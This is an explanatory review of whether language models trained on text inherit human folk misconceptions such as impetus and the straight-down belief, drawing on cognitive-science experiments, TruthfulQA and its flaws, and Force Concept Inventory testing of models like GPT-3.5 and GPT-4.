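# Do text-trained language models inherit human folk misconceptions, and does it matter for agents?

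## Human intuitive theories and what it would mean for a language model to inherit them

A folk misconception is a systematic mistake about how the world works that many people share, such as the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. Psychologists trace many of these mistakes to intuitive theories, or folk theories, which are the untaught and mostly tacit causal beliefs people use to explain and predict motion, living things and one another's behaviour. Large language models get most of their knowledge of the world from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up any folk misconceptions the writers held. Whether they have is partly a scientific question about what text can teach. It also matters in practice, because companies now use language models as agents that carry out tasks over many steps, and an agent with a wrong idea of how things behave may do the wrong thing.

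One of the best-known human errors is expecting a ball that leaves a curved tube to keep curving. Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green, psychologists at Johns Hopkins University, gave 47 students diagrams of balls moving along curved paths and asked them to draw what each ball would do once nothing was bending its path. The correct answer is always a straight line. The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics* reported in December 1980 that 33 percent of the students drew a curved path for a ball leaving a C-shaped tube, and 51 percent did so for a spiral tube. For a ball whirled on a string, 30 percent made the same kind of mistake. Only 15 of the students had never studied physics; 22 had taken a high-school course, and 10 had taken at least one in college.

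These students made the same mistake, and in interviews some of them explained it the same way, saying that the tube or string gives the ball a curving "momentum" that carries it round for a while and then wears off. Medieval scholars had a similar idea, called impetus. McCloskey (1983), in *Naive Theories of Motion*, concluded that people build well-developed theories of motion from everyday experience, and that these theories resemble physics before Newton. The Johns Hopkins group also warned teachers that a course that ignores such preconceptions may only give students "new terminology" for their old beliefs.

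### Intuitive theories of motion, life and mind

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, an intuitive theory covers a limited domain, nearly always concerns causes, and is coherent. For example, the belief that dogs are predators whose wolf ancestors were tamed by people is a theory because much else follows from it, whereas the facts that dogs chase squirrels, lick faces and chew bones are just a list. This coherence makes the errors systematic. One wrong assumption about curved motion produces wrong predictions about objects moving through curved tubes, swinging on strings, or following any other curved path.

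A second common error in intuitive physics is the straight-down belief, the expectation that an object dropped from a moving carrier will fall vertically. The object actually keeps the carrier's forward speed and lands well ahead of the point of release. Vicovaro's review *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* (2023) describes how McCloskey and colleagues tested this belief in 1983. About half of the participants drew the object's path as a vertical line. The researchers then asked people to drop a ball onto a target on the floor while walking in a straight line, and about half released it directly above the target and missed.

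Intuitive biology relies on essentialism, the assumption that every kind of living thing has an inner nature that makes it what it is. This assumption often leads to correct judgments, as when preschool children in an example from *Illusory Essences* judge that painting stripes on a horse does not make it a zebra. But it fails for evolution, because natural selection works on differences between members of a species, and those differences look like noise if all the members share one fixed essence.

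Purpose-based explanation, or teleology, explains a feature by what it is good for. This is the right way to explain a hammer, but *Darwin's tales*, an analysis of children's books about evolution, counts it as a misconception in explanations of evolution because it leaves out variation, randomness and probability. Kelemen and Rosset showed in 2009 that adults who reject such explanations on reflection still accept some of them when they have to answer fast. Vitalism is the idea that living bodies run on a life force that food and air replenish and the organs circulate. It is unusual on this list because children who adopt it are usually making progress. It replaces an earlier belief that the body does things because its owner wants to.

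Biology courses seem to change these ways of thinking less than one would hope. Northeastern University's *Why biology students have misconceptions about science* describes a study in which 137 undergraduates rated their agreement with six false statements, each reflecting one of these ways of thinking. Among biology majors, 93 percent agreed with at least one statement, compared with 98 percent of the other students. Agreeing with one statement out of six is a low threshold, but the gap between the two groups should still have been larger.

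The intuitive theory of mind, which philosophers call folk psychology, explains what people do by what they believe and want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* notes that moral, legal, educational and clinical practices may rest on it. People who use this theory to predict someone's behavior usually assume that the person will act rationally, that is, do what best serves their desires given their beliefs, but people often don't. Vicovaro gives the example of judging whether a treatment works. People should compare how often patients recover with and without the treatment, but they tend to count only recoveries, and so they credit useless treatments. An observer who expects patients to weigh the evidence properly will therefore be wrong about which treatments they take.

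Popular myths about the mind, such as the claim that people use only ten percent of their brains, are explicit. People state them outright, and others write articles refuting them. The assumption of rationality, by contrast, is a tacit error that shows in predictions and word choice, though hardly anyone states it or argues against it. The impetus theory is mostly tacit too, at least outside physics education.

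### What schooling does to the errors

*Ghosts of Theories Past* (Shtulman and Valcarcel, 2011) used response times to test whether science lessons replace people's intuitive theories. In the study, 65 undergraduates marked 200 statements as true or false as quickly as they could, across ten fields from fractions to thermodynamics. Intuition and science agree on half of the statements ("The moon revolves around the Earth") and conflict on the other half ("The sun revolves around the Earth"). If learning the science erased the old theory, the conflicting statements should have been no harder to judge than their counterparts.

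The conflicting statements were harder in every field. Accuracy dropped by 8 to 29 percentage points, and answers took 0.1 to 0.6 seconds longer, though in two of the ten fields the delay was small enough to be due to chance. Shtulman and Valcarcel published a larger version in 2012. Bonar reports in *Science Fact or Fiction* that it covered 150 students, all with more than three college courses in mathematics and science, and that the pattern held in all ten fields. Students who knew more about a field took longer over its conflicting statements than students who knew less. This suggests that the intuition survives and competes with what students have learned.

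The case is weaker for motion. The 65 students scored 50 percent on conflicting statements about mechanics, which is no better than chance, and many of them may never have learned Newton's theory. Shtulman and Valcarcel argued that students were not simply falling back on intuition in the fields that people learn late, including mechanics, because the delay was longer in those fields (507 milliseconds) than in the fields that people learn early (375 milliseconds). But the field-by-field times in the same paper show the opposite pattern, averaging 300 milliseconds for the late fields and 376 for the early ones. So some students were probably suppressing their intuitions about mechanics while others simply relied on them.

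Shtulman and Young (2023), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, gave 138 undergraduates the timed task before and after a tutorial that refuted common misconceptions about life and matter. The students became more accurate on the counterintuitive statements but no faster. Shtulman and Young also review work showing that science professors are slower and less accurate in agreeing that air is made of matter than in agreeing that rocks are. Brain scans of people who answer such questions correctly show extra activity in regions involved in inhibition. Patients with Alzheimer's disease, whose inhibition is failing, return to the intuitive answers even when they have time to think. According to Cognition and Culture's *How persistent are intuitive (erroneous) beliefs?*, even expert physicists who see a moving object vanish tend to remember it a little further along an impetus-style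 path than it really was.

So a person can state the right theory and pass an exam on it, yet retain a wrong one that can still affect their reasoning. Tests of language models should allow for the same possibility, although a model may not be built the same way.

### The dispute over people's sense of physics

People catch balls, stack plates and pour coffee without much trouble, which suggests that they understand motion reasonably well. Since the early 2010s, a number of cognitive scientists have argued that this understanding is basically sound. On this account, which Kubricht, Holyoak and Lu reviewed in 2017, the mind works like the physics engine of a video game. It represents a scene roughly, as objects with positions, speeds and weights, and simulates what happens next in small steps under approximately Newtonian rules. Because perception is noisy, it runs the simulation several times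 from slightly different starting values and judges by how often each outcome occurs. If a tower of blocks falls in most runs, it looks unstable. The account attributes mistakes to this noise or to shortcuts that save effort, and holds that the rules themselves are about right.

In *Intuitive reasoning about abstract and familiar physics problems*, Kaiser, Jonides and Alexander (1986) set a clear plastic spiral tube on a table and asked 80 students to draw the path of a ball bearing rolling out of it, and also the path of water from a hose connected to it. The same physics makes both paths straight, but 53 students drew a straight line for the water and only 31 did for the ball. Getting the water right did not reliably help with the ball, even when the ball problem came immediately afterwards. Kaiser and colleagues suggested that people first search their memory for something similar, such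 as a garden hose, and fall back on general ideas about motion, which include impetus, only when they find nothing.

Physically doing a task can also improve accuracy. In *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief*, people made the usual mistake when they predicted the path of a ball leaving a curved tube, but were more accurate when they had to catch a real ball. Smith, Battaglia and Vul argue more generally, in *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains*, that accuracy depends much more on what people have to do with their physical knowledge than on which area of physics the question comes from.

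Some of these errors persist in realistic settings. The walkers who missed their target were handling a real ball. Vicovaro's review describes other cases. People who can pick up the objects in question still expect heavy ones to fall much faster than light ones. People watching realistic videos of two spheres rolling down ramps and steps did worse than chance at judging which would land first. People walking past a mirror expect to see their reflection too early, and the error is larger in a real room than on paper. Vicovaro attributes such errors to overgeneralisation. Pushing and kicking things teaches people that a harder push means more speed and that motion dies away, and they then apply these lessons where they do not hold. Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2021), in *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning*, argue that simulation with a mental physics engine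 is at most a small part of a larger system that draws on many other mental processes. Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues, in *Limits on simulation approaches in intuitive physics*, set out three commitments that any simulation theory must make and find that they make such theories less plausible.

Even if the simulation account is wrong, McCloskey's may not be right. Cooke and Breedin found that people's answers and explanations changed with how the experimenters displayed the problem and collected responses, and they saw little evidence that an impetus theory was driving either. Hubbard (2022) describes a split between researchers who treat impetus as an implicit theory and those who treat it as a heuristic. As a heuristic, it works reasonably well in ordinary life, where there is a lot of friction. The entry on intuitive physics in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports no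 strong consensus, and some current proposals combine simulation with heuristics.

The dispute matters less for language models than it might seem. Most of the evidence suggests that people make the most mistakes about physics when they reason in words or sketches about an unfamiliar set-up, and the fewest when they watch or handle the objects. Writing preserves the verbal reasoning, so under either account of the mind, a system that learns from writing gets the weaker part of people's understanding of physics and very little of their practical skill.

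### World models, text-trained models and agents

The idea that people carry simplified internal copies of the world goes back at least to Kenneth Craik in 1943. The purpose of such a copy is planning. A creature that can imagine what will happen next can discover that a step leads into a pit without taking it, provided it imagines correctly. In a machine, a world model is whatever lets the system predict how a situation will develop, including in response to its own actions. It need not be a separate component. Nobody designs one into a language model, so if one exists, it formed during training.

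A text-trained model is a language model that learns about the world mainly by predicting written text. During training, software feeds the model a passage, compares the model's guess about the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that word more likely. After very many repetitions, the model can continue almost any text. Developers then add post-training, which covers instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and anything else that shapes how the model answers. The definition includes "mainly" because many current models also learn from images, or from trial and error in software.

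An agent is a model that carries out actions over several steps, in software or through a robot, and observes the result of each action before choosing the next. Each choice relies on some expectation of what the action will do, even if the agent never writes that expectation down.

### Four meanings of "the model has the misconception"

Suppose that a language model plans deliveries for a drone that flies level at 10 metres per second, 20 metres above the ground, and lets packages go without stopping. A package takes about two seconds to fall from that height. It keeps moving forward at the drone's speed in the meantime, so it lands about 20 metres past the release point if one ignores air resistance. To say that the model "has" the straight-down belief could mean any of four things:

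- The model repeats the claim. Someone asks where the package will land, and it answers "directly below".
- The model imitates someone who holds the belief. It is writing dialogue for a confused character, or continuing a forum post by a writer who has already made the mistake, and the wrong answer is the likeliest next line.
- The model represents the claim as true. Its internal activity treats "the package falls straight down" the way it treats other true statements. Researchers look for this with a probe, a simple classifier that they train to read information off a model's internal activity.
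- The model uses the claim in prediction and action. It tells the drone to release the package right above the doorstep.

What a model states can easily differ from what it relies on. It might repeat a myth because the question echoes a familiar sentence, but never use that myth for anything else. It might also recite Newton's first law word for word and still put the release point in the wrong place. People do this too. One of Kaiser and colleagues' participants, who had earned A grades in two years of high-school physics, correctly expected water and bullets to leave a curved tube in a straight line. The same student expected the ball to go on "following around the tube", and brought up inertia while trying to explain why. The ball-catching experiment shows that people's actions may also be more accurate than their stated beliefs.

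Of the four, use in prediction and action matters most for agents because it alone directly affects where the package lands. A false statement in a chat does harm through a reader, who can doubt it or look it up. A false expectation inside a plan may never be stated. The plan may just contain the instruction "release at the target coordinates", which doesn't look like a claim about physics. Question-and-answer tests can therefore mislead in both directions, since a model may answer wrongly but act correctly, or give textbook answers and still drop the package in the wrong place.

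### Inherited errors and knowledge gaps

A model inherits a misconception when it makes the same error as people because its training text contains that error. A knowledge gap is a failure from missing or unused knowledge that does not follow the human pattern. A model that gets the curved tube wrong may have inherited the misconception, have a knowledge gap, or, if it is working from a picture, have misread the drawing.

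Shtulman and Valcarcel's design shows how one might start to separate them, and also shows the limits of accuracy scores. Half of the statements in each of their two groups are true, so we can easily work out what different kinds of answerer would score.

| Who is answering | Intuition and science agree | Intuition and science conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the science | 100% | 100% |
| Guesses, or always answers "true" | 50% | 50% |
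| Knows the everyday facts and guesses at the rest | 100% | 50% |
| Follows the intuitive theory throughout | 100% | 0% |
| Shtulman and Valcarcel's students, on mechanics | 78% | 50% |

A model that fails equally in both columns lacks knowledge, but one that scores far below half in the right-hand column is following something like the human theory. Scores between these two patterns are ambiguous. For example, the students' results on mechanics could come from a mixture of Newtonians and believers in impetus, or from people who know some everyday facts and guess the rest.

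Wrong answers can help distinguish a misconception from ignorance when a question has more than one possible wrong answer. In the tube problem, someone with no idea might bend the ball's path in either direction or have the ball stop, while someone with the impetus idea continues the curve of the tube. Human errors also vary with the set-up in ways that ignorance would not predict. They are more common for a spiral tube than for a C-shaped one, and for a ball than for water. If a model's errors varied in the same way, it would be hard to attribute them to ignorance alone. That would still not prove inheritance, which is defined partly by what causes the errors. The model might draw curves simply because the word "curved" is in the question, and ruling that out requires changing the wording or the training text.

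Whether an error comes from a gap in knowledge or an inherited misconception affects how a developer should fix it. New facts may well fix a gap, but a model with an inherited misconception may already contain the right facts and still use the wrong ones, as students sometimes do. A person checking an agent's plan may also miss an inherited error, because it looks sensible and they quite possibly share it, whereas errors from gaps tend to look strange.

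## Which human errors training on text should pass on

Before testing a language model, we can make a fair guess about which human errors it will pick up, based on what training rewards and what people have written about the subject.

### What next-word prediction rewards

During training, a model predicts the next word by assigning a probability to each candidate. The training software then calculates a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next word. The penalty is near zero if that probability was close to 1, and large if it was close to 0. Training makes the average penalty as small as possible, and the penalty doesn't depend on whether the passage is true.

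Suppose that many passages answer the same question about a moving object. In 60 percent of them the answer is wrong, always in the same way, and in 40 percent it is right. Nothing earlier in a passage indicates which it will be. If the model gives the wrong answer a probability of q, its average penalty is

−0.6 ln(q) − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

The average loss is smallest, at 0.67, when q is exactly 0.6. A model that put 90 percent on the right answer would have a loss of 1.42, so training would push it back towards the error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that the optimal base model (a model before post-training) matches the distribution of its training text. Reaching that optimum would take a prohibitive amount of data, so real models only approximate it.

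How often a user sees the wrong answer also depends on how the software turns probabilities into words. If it samples, drawing each answer in proportion to its probability, about 60 answers in 100 will be wrong. If it always picks the most likely answer, all 100 will be wrong, even though only a modest majority of the text gives that answer. Many systems use a setting in between, called a low temperature, which increases the top answer's lead. At a temperature of one half, the 60 percent becomes 69.

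The same arithmetic favours the right answer when the wrong answers differ from one another. If the 60 percent were split evenly among three mistakes, each would have 20 percent, and the right answer would be the most likely. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, warns that a model that merely copies frequencies can therefore appear to prefer the truth. This does not apply to folk misconceptions, because people who hold one tend to make the same mistake.

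How likely a model should be to repeat an error depends on the context. Suppose 200 of 1,000 passages on the question read like a physics textbook, and 10 of those contain the error, as do 590 of the other 800. The best prediction is then a 5 percent chance of the error after text that reads like a textbook and about a 74 percent chance after other text. A system that always takes the model's likeliest answer would be right every time after textbook-like text, such as an exam question, and wrong every time after other text, such as a delivery schedule.

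### TruthfulQA and the trouble with larger models

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) was the first large test of this reasoning. It distinguishes two reasons a model might give a false answer. OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 14,812 when asked for 1,241 × 123, which is 152,643. Hardly anyone has written that wrong answer, so the mistake reflects a knowledge gap, and a model that learned its text better should make fewer like it. But GPT-3 also answered that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis, which plenty of people have written. Lin and colleagues called this an imitative falsehood, a false answer that is likely given the training text, and a model that learned its text better should give more of them.

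TruthfulQA has 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief, in 38 categories including health, law and superstition. Questions that GPT-3 consistently got right were removed to make the benchmark harder, which left 437, and another 380 were then written without that filter. The best model gave true answers to 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for the human score. That score came from one person who answered 250 questions with internet access, so it doesn't show how many people hold the false beliefs.

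As predicted, larger models gave fewer true answers. The smallest GPT-3, with 350 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers), answered 37 percent of the questions truthfully, and the largest, with 175 billion, only 20 percent. But part of this drop occurred because Lin and colleagues scored vague answers as true. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. The smallest model gave answers that were both true and informative to 14 percent of the questions, and the largest to 18 percent.

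Still, larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they could not avoid answering. But when the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. The largest GPT-3 made the common mistake of placing the origin of fortune cookies in China, but it correctly placed the origin of chocolate chip cookies in the United States. A lack of general ability does not easily explain that pair of answers.

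The researchers also varied the prompt. When it was full of conspiracy theories, the largest GPT-3 gave true answers to 12.5 percent of the questions. When it introduced the answers as those of a careful "Professor Smith", the model reached the 58 percent mentioned above. The professor prompt mostly stopped the model from giving wrong answers, so the improvement is weak evidence of the textbook effect. The professor was instructed to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, and the model often gave that reply, which counted as true. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18 to 21 percent.

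In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) looked at eleven tasks on which larger models had done worse, and found that even larger models did better again on six of them. They noted that earlier work had found the same pattern on TruthfulQA. They tentatively suggest that a medium-sized model does worse because it has learned an easier task that interferes with the intended one, while a large model has learned to ignore the easier task. For TruthfulQA, the easier task might be completing a familiar saying.

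*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, published by the benchmark's creators in January 2025, reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human level. Scores now seemed to rise with model size even in base models. Newer models also do well on the ten misconception questions in *MRI-Eval* (2026), a test about medical scanners. Claude Opus 4.6 got all ten right and GPT-5.4 got nine. The four models that made mistakes all missed the same question, which could be due to a shared misconception or a badly written question.

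### What is wrong with the benchmark

High scores on TruthfulQA are weaker evidence than they look, because a system can do well on the multiple-choice versions without knowing the facts. In the original multiple-choice version, each question had one right answer and several wrong ones, and many of the wrong ones were paraphrases of each other. If two answers mean the same thing, neither can be the only correct one, so a test-taker can rule out both. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, showed that simple rules of this kind could in theory reach 79.6 percent with the question hidden.

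The creators responded with a version that has one right and one wrong answer per question. They argued that models had probably not been exploiting the old flaw, since nearly all of them scored higher on the new version. That argument is not very strong, because random guessing scores 50 percent with two options.

The new version also has problems. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to choose between the two answers without seeing the question, and it was right 83 percent of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from real knowledge, since one hardly needs the question to reject "Broomsticks can be used for flying". Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, ruled out knowledge by using only six features of an answer's style, such as its length, hedging and number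 of negations, and still identified true answers 68.9 percent of the time. Most of the predictive power came from negation. According to the project's summary page, *judging by the cover*, 25 percent of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6 percent of false ones.

This matters for inheritance because the questions are about myths, and the right reply to a myth is usually "no". A model that became more sceptical in tone would score higher even if it knew no more than before. Namjoo and colleagues have released a cleaned set of 476 pairs on which the style features do little better than chance. Chandak and colleagues recommend dropping the options and letting the model answer in its own words, then having a second model compare its reply with a reference answer.

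The benchmark also covers only one kind of error, the explicit myth. Lin and colleagues searched the web for common misconceptions, superstitions and conspiracy theories to write the false answers, and took true answers from Wikipedia and similar sources. An error could be included only if people state it and a written correction exists, so we can learn very little from TruthfulQA about tacit errors.

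### Why models often side with the truth

If training only copies the mix of claims in the text, it is a little surprising that models are right as often as they are. Researchers have proposed several explanations that lead to different predictions about folk misconceptions.

The simplest way for a model to avoid inheriting an error is to give the most common answer, since most writers are right on most questions. This works for the capital of France but fails where most writers are wrong. Counting how often a false sentence appears also overstates its support, because an article that debunks the ten-percent-of-the-brain myth has to repeat it. The relevant measure is how often passages that raise the question go on to answer it wrongly.

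Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models learn to recognise kinds of source. Reliable sources resemble one another in style and in which facts they get right. To predict text well, a model has to work out what kind of source it is reading, so it forms a "persona" for truthful writers that covers many subjects. It can then give a true answer even when most text on the question is wrong, if the context suggests a truthful writer.

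They tested this on Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model. A probe of Alpaca's internal activity as it processed a question could predict, better than chance, whether its answer would be true. They then trained Alpaca further on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on other questions that shared no facts with the first set. Its share of true answers rose from 39 to 74 percent, while training on ordinary trivia did not help.

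Some of that gain may have come from the benchmark's bias towards "no", a risk that Joshi and colleagues mention. On a separate set of misconception questions, the same training raised the score only from 54 to 59 percent, which is within the margin of error. Training on false answers did carry over to these questions, cutting the score to 31 percent. So Alpaca seems to have learned something general about untruthful sources, but the evidence for a general truthful persona is weaker.

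A second experiment used a tiny model trained from scratch on made-up arithmetic. Each line of text named a source and gave an equation, and each operator had a true and a false meaning. When some sources were truthful about nearly everything, the model gave mostly true answers for a truthful source, even on an operator it had never seen that source use. This generalisation failed when every source was right about some operators and wrong about others. Probes also showed that the model computed both the true and the false answer, and seemed to select between them according to the source. This resembles Shtulman and Valcarcel's experiments, in which students' intuitions survived alongside the science they had learned.

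For tacit errors, real text probably looks more like the second version. A journalist who is careful about vaccines and election results may never have studied mechanics, and will describe a thrown or dropped object the way anyone else would. If writers who are reliable on other topics share the error, imitating them does not remove it.

The third explanation is consistency. True statements in different documents support one another, while mistakes vary and are harder to predict, so a model that compresses its text into general patterns may favour the truth. Krestnikov found that small models somewhat preferred correct solutions to random errors, but generally not to errors that followed one consistent rule. Folk misconceptions come from intuitive theories and are therefore consistent, so this preference may not stop models from learning them.

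The last explanation is post-training. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training on human ratings reduces common misconceptions. Base models also score well below chat models of similar general ability on TruthfulQA, according to its creators. However, *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) measured an average drop of 25 percent in TruthfulQA accuracy after training on human preferences, though it used a multiple-choice format with four or five options.

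Post-training also seems to add little knowledge. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 averaged 73.7 percent on multiple-choice exams before this stage and 74.0 percent after it. If post-training mainly changes which of several available answers a model gives, its success depends on raters preferring the right one. Raters who believe that a dropped package falls straight down will reward that answer. Training against an answer key avoids this problem, but only for questions that someone has thought to write. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) also notes that rewards which only distinguish right from wrong make a model's confidence a poorer guide to its accuracy. After such training, a confident answer doesn't necessarily mean that the text the model learned from agreed on it.

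### Resnik's argument that models cannot tell fact from prejudice

Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, doubts that any of this solves the problem. A language model is good to the extent that it matches the distribution of human text, and matching it closely means capturing much of what the writers had in their heads. Resnik includes grammar and "naïve physics" in this, but also stereotypes and a habit of treating misinformation the same as fact, none of which the training objective labels.

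Resnik's main example is the word "nurse". By definition, a nurse works in healthcare. Nurses are also likely to wear blue at work, but only by current custom. A nurse is statistically likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, but it would be wrong to assume from this that a woman at a party is a nurse. To the model, all three are facts about which words occur together, and Resnik argues that it has no basis for telling them apart.

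Resnik thinks post-training doesn't solve this problem, because developers keep the model close to its original state. If training it for human approval changes it too much, it can start to produce gibberish. Resnik cites a study by Hofmann and colleagues in which models expressed positive views of African Americans when asked directly, but still showed prejudice against text written in African American dialect. A good answer to a direct question therefore doesn't show that the underlying bias has gone.

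The argument is about social bias and needs some adjusting for physics or biology. Resnik admits having no proof that models fail to pick up the relevant distinctions. For many factual errors, the text itself contains clues, such as fact-checks, textbooks and the style of careful writers. If base models become more truthful as they grow, as TruthfulQA's creators believe, then training on text alone can make some use of those clues. Resnik would reply that direct answers prove little, and the benchmark's flaws partly support that reply. But the argument is most convincing for errors that nobody corrects in writing, because the text may then contain no clues.

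### What writers leave out

Text is also a skewed record of the world because people seldom write down what everyone knows. Researchers call this reporting bias. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) repeats Gordon and Van Durme's example that "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe", though breathing is far more common. The paper studies models that learn from captioned images and concludes that larger models do not overcome the problem.

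Reporting bias alone produces knowledge gaps that look nothing like human errors. People write about murder more often than breathing, but nobody believes that murder is more common. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) reports a related weakness, that language models' predictions "do not reliably differentiate impossible from improbable events". Both kinds of event are rare in text, so frequency is of little use in telling which of them could happen.

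Models sometimes appear to lack knowledge that they have but do not use. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models everyday tasks with an obvious but unstated requirement and distracting details such as numbers. The title's example is walking to a car wash, which defeats the purpose however near it is. The models often missed the requirement, but could often state the relevant fact when the researchers removed the original framing. People would rarely make this mistake, so the models did not inherit it from them.

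But reporting bias helps tacit errors survive. People who see a ball leave a curved tube in a straight line have little reason to write about it, so text rarely includes the observations that would correct the belief that the ball keeps curving.

### Predicting whether a model will inherit an error

Explicit myths should fade as models improve. A model will learn the myths, but it will also learn their refutations, which label them with words like "misconception" and appear in sources that are right about other things. Post-training can then favour the refutations. Tacit errors should last longer because they have few written corrections. An error should also be more firmly entrenched in a model trained only on text that predates its correction.

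People seldom state tacit errors, so a model probably learns them from descriptions that reflect their consequences. A novelist has a bomber release its load when it is directly over the bridge, and a sports writer describes a ball as running out of the force of the kick. Neither passage states a theory of motion, but a model trained on thousands like them will predict the next word better if its predictions match the writers' assumptions. The training text also includes reports of real events, which record where a dropped package landed whatever the reporter believes about motion. Tacit errors should therefore be strongest where people write about what they imagine or explain, and weakest where they record what they saw.

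A false claim may also influence the rest of an answer even after the model corrects it. *MedRedFlag* (2026) tested models on real health questions that contain a false assumption. GPT-5 addressed the assumption in 88 percent of its responses but still went along with it in 73 percent, so at least 61 percent did both.

Before testing a model for a particular error, then, it is worth asking:

- Do the passages that get the matter wrong get it wrong in the same way? Scattered mistakes tend to cancel out.
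- Do other texts name the error and correct it, and would those corrections come up in the setting where the model will work?
- Are writers mostly reporting what they observed, or what they assumed would happen?
- Are people who are reliable on other subjects also right about this one?
- Would a human rater notice the mistake, or does an answer key cover it?
- Could the model work out the right answer from other things it knows, and would anything in the task prompt it to do so?

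Applied to the errors described so far, these questions give the following predictions.

| Error | Written corrections | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| People use ten percent of their brains | Many, and they name the myth | Fades, except in fiction or when imitating a believer |
| A ball leaving a curved tube keeps curving | Common in physics teaching, rare elsewhere | Right on the classic puzzle, at risk in an unfamiliar setting |
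| A package dropped from a moving carrier falls straight down | Common in physics teaching, rare elsewhere | Right in an exam, at risk in a story or a plan |
| All members of a species share one essence | Some in biology teaching, while everyday wording suggests the error | Right on definitions, at risk in explanations |
| People do what best serves their desires, given their beliefs | Few that address a particular case | Persists in predictions of what people will do |

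The two errors about motion are the most useful for a first test. Physics teachers have discussed the curved-tube puzzle for decades, so a model's training text may well include both the puzzle and its answer. If the model has still inherited the error, it should answer the puzzle correctly but make the error when the same physics appears in a setting that no textbook describes.

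## Testing a model for human errors about motion and force

Many students can recite Newton's laws and still expect a ball to keep curving, a pattern physics teachers have long needed to detect. They use concept inventories, multiple-choice tests in which each wrong option, or distractor, matches a known misconception. Since 2023, researchers have also given these tests to language models.

### How a concept inventory works

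The best-known test for these errors is the Force Concept Inventory, which Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer published in 1992. It has 30 five-option questions about force and motion, none of which requires a calculation. According to *What Do Visualization Instructors Want Students to Learn?* (2026), the inventory's creators recommended it as a tool "to identify and classify misconceptions" and saw limited value in it for placing students in courses. They took a score of 60 percent to mean that a student has barely begun to think in Newton's terms.

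The distractors, or wrong answer options, come from students. *The Benefits and Challenges of a Quantum Computing Concept Inventory* (2025) describes the usual method. Developers draft questions, ask students to think aloud while answering them, and turn the students' mistakes into distractors. They then give the test to a large group to check that it is reliable.

Here is a paraphrase of one question. Seen from above, a ball on a string swings anticlockwise in a horizontal circle. The string breaks just as the ball is heading north. Which way does the ball go? The centre of the circle is to the west of the ball when the string breaks, so east is outward. The options below follow the wording West (2023) used in *Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4* for models that could not see the original drawing.

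| Path | What choosing it suggests about a student |
|---|---|
| (a) North at first, then curving west | The ball keeps some of its circular motion, as in the impetus theory |
| (b) Straight north | The student has the right answer |
| (c) Straight north-east | An outward push combines with the forward motion |
| (d) East at first, then curving north | An outward push acts first, and then the forward motion takes over |
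| (e) Straight east | An outward force was pulling on the ball all along, and only the string held it in |

The pattern of wrong answers is more useful to a teacher than the score. If half the class chooses (a), the next lesson should probably be about impetus.

A language model's answers are harder to interpret this way. Every wrong option matches some misconception, so a program that chose at random would appear to hold several of them and would pick the impetus answer a fifth of the time. A wrong answer is therefore evidence of a human error only if the model favours the same wrong options as people do, or explains its choice with the same mistaken idea.

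### Adapting the test to a language model

A test first requires questions that the model has not seen. The Force Concept Inventory is over thirty years old, and a model may have learned the answers from its training text. West checked that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplied much of that text, had not indexed the few websites most likely to hold solutions. Reid and Galloway, in *Whither A.I. tutors in physics?*, rewrote five of the questions to test the same ideas with different objects. Using an unpublished inventory is safer still.

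Many inventory questions rely on a drawing, so a model may fail because it misreads the drawing. Describing the drawing in words avoids this but can give away the answer. West used compass directions for the options instead of describing the correct path as "tangential to the circle", because a model could link "tangential" with circular motion without working out where the ball goes.

Each question also needs many runs, because a model's answer can change from one attempt to the next. When West asked GPT-3.5 for up to ten fresh answers to each question, about a third of the answers varied significantly. A model that makes no mistakes in 30 runs probably has an error rate below 10 percent on that wording. But running one model 30 times is more like asking one person 30 times than asking 30 people, so testers should vary the wording too.

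Someone then has to read the model's explanations and judge separately whether it described the scene correctly, used the right physics, and chose the option its reasoning led to. This can reveal cases where only the answer or only the reasoning is right.

Finally, the tester compares the model's wrong choices with those of people who took the same test, because a model can match people's scores while making different errors. In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that a video-trained model scored within about one percentage point of people at predicting collisions, but its predictions about which objects would collide often differed from theirs.

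### Early results from ChatGPT and GPT-4

In *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?*, Kortemeyer (2023) gave the Force Concept Inventory to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. It got 18 of the 30 questions right, and Kortemeyer matched at least 8 of the 12 wrong answers to common student errors. For example, ChatGPT chose options in which an object immediately moves in the direction of a push, regardless of how it was moving before, and options in which the more active of two objects exerts the greater force.

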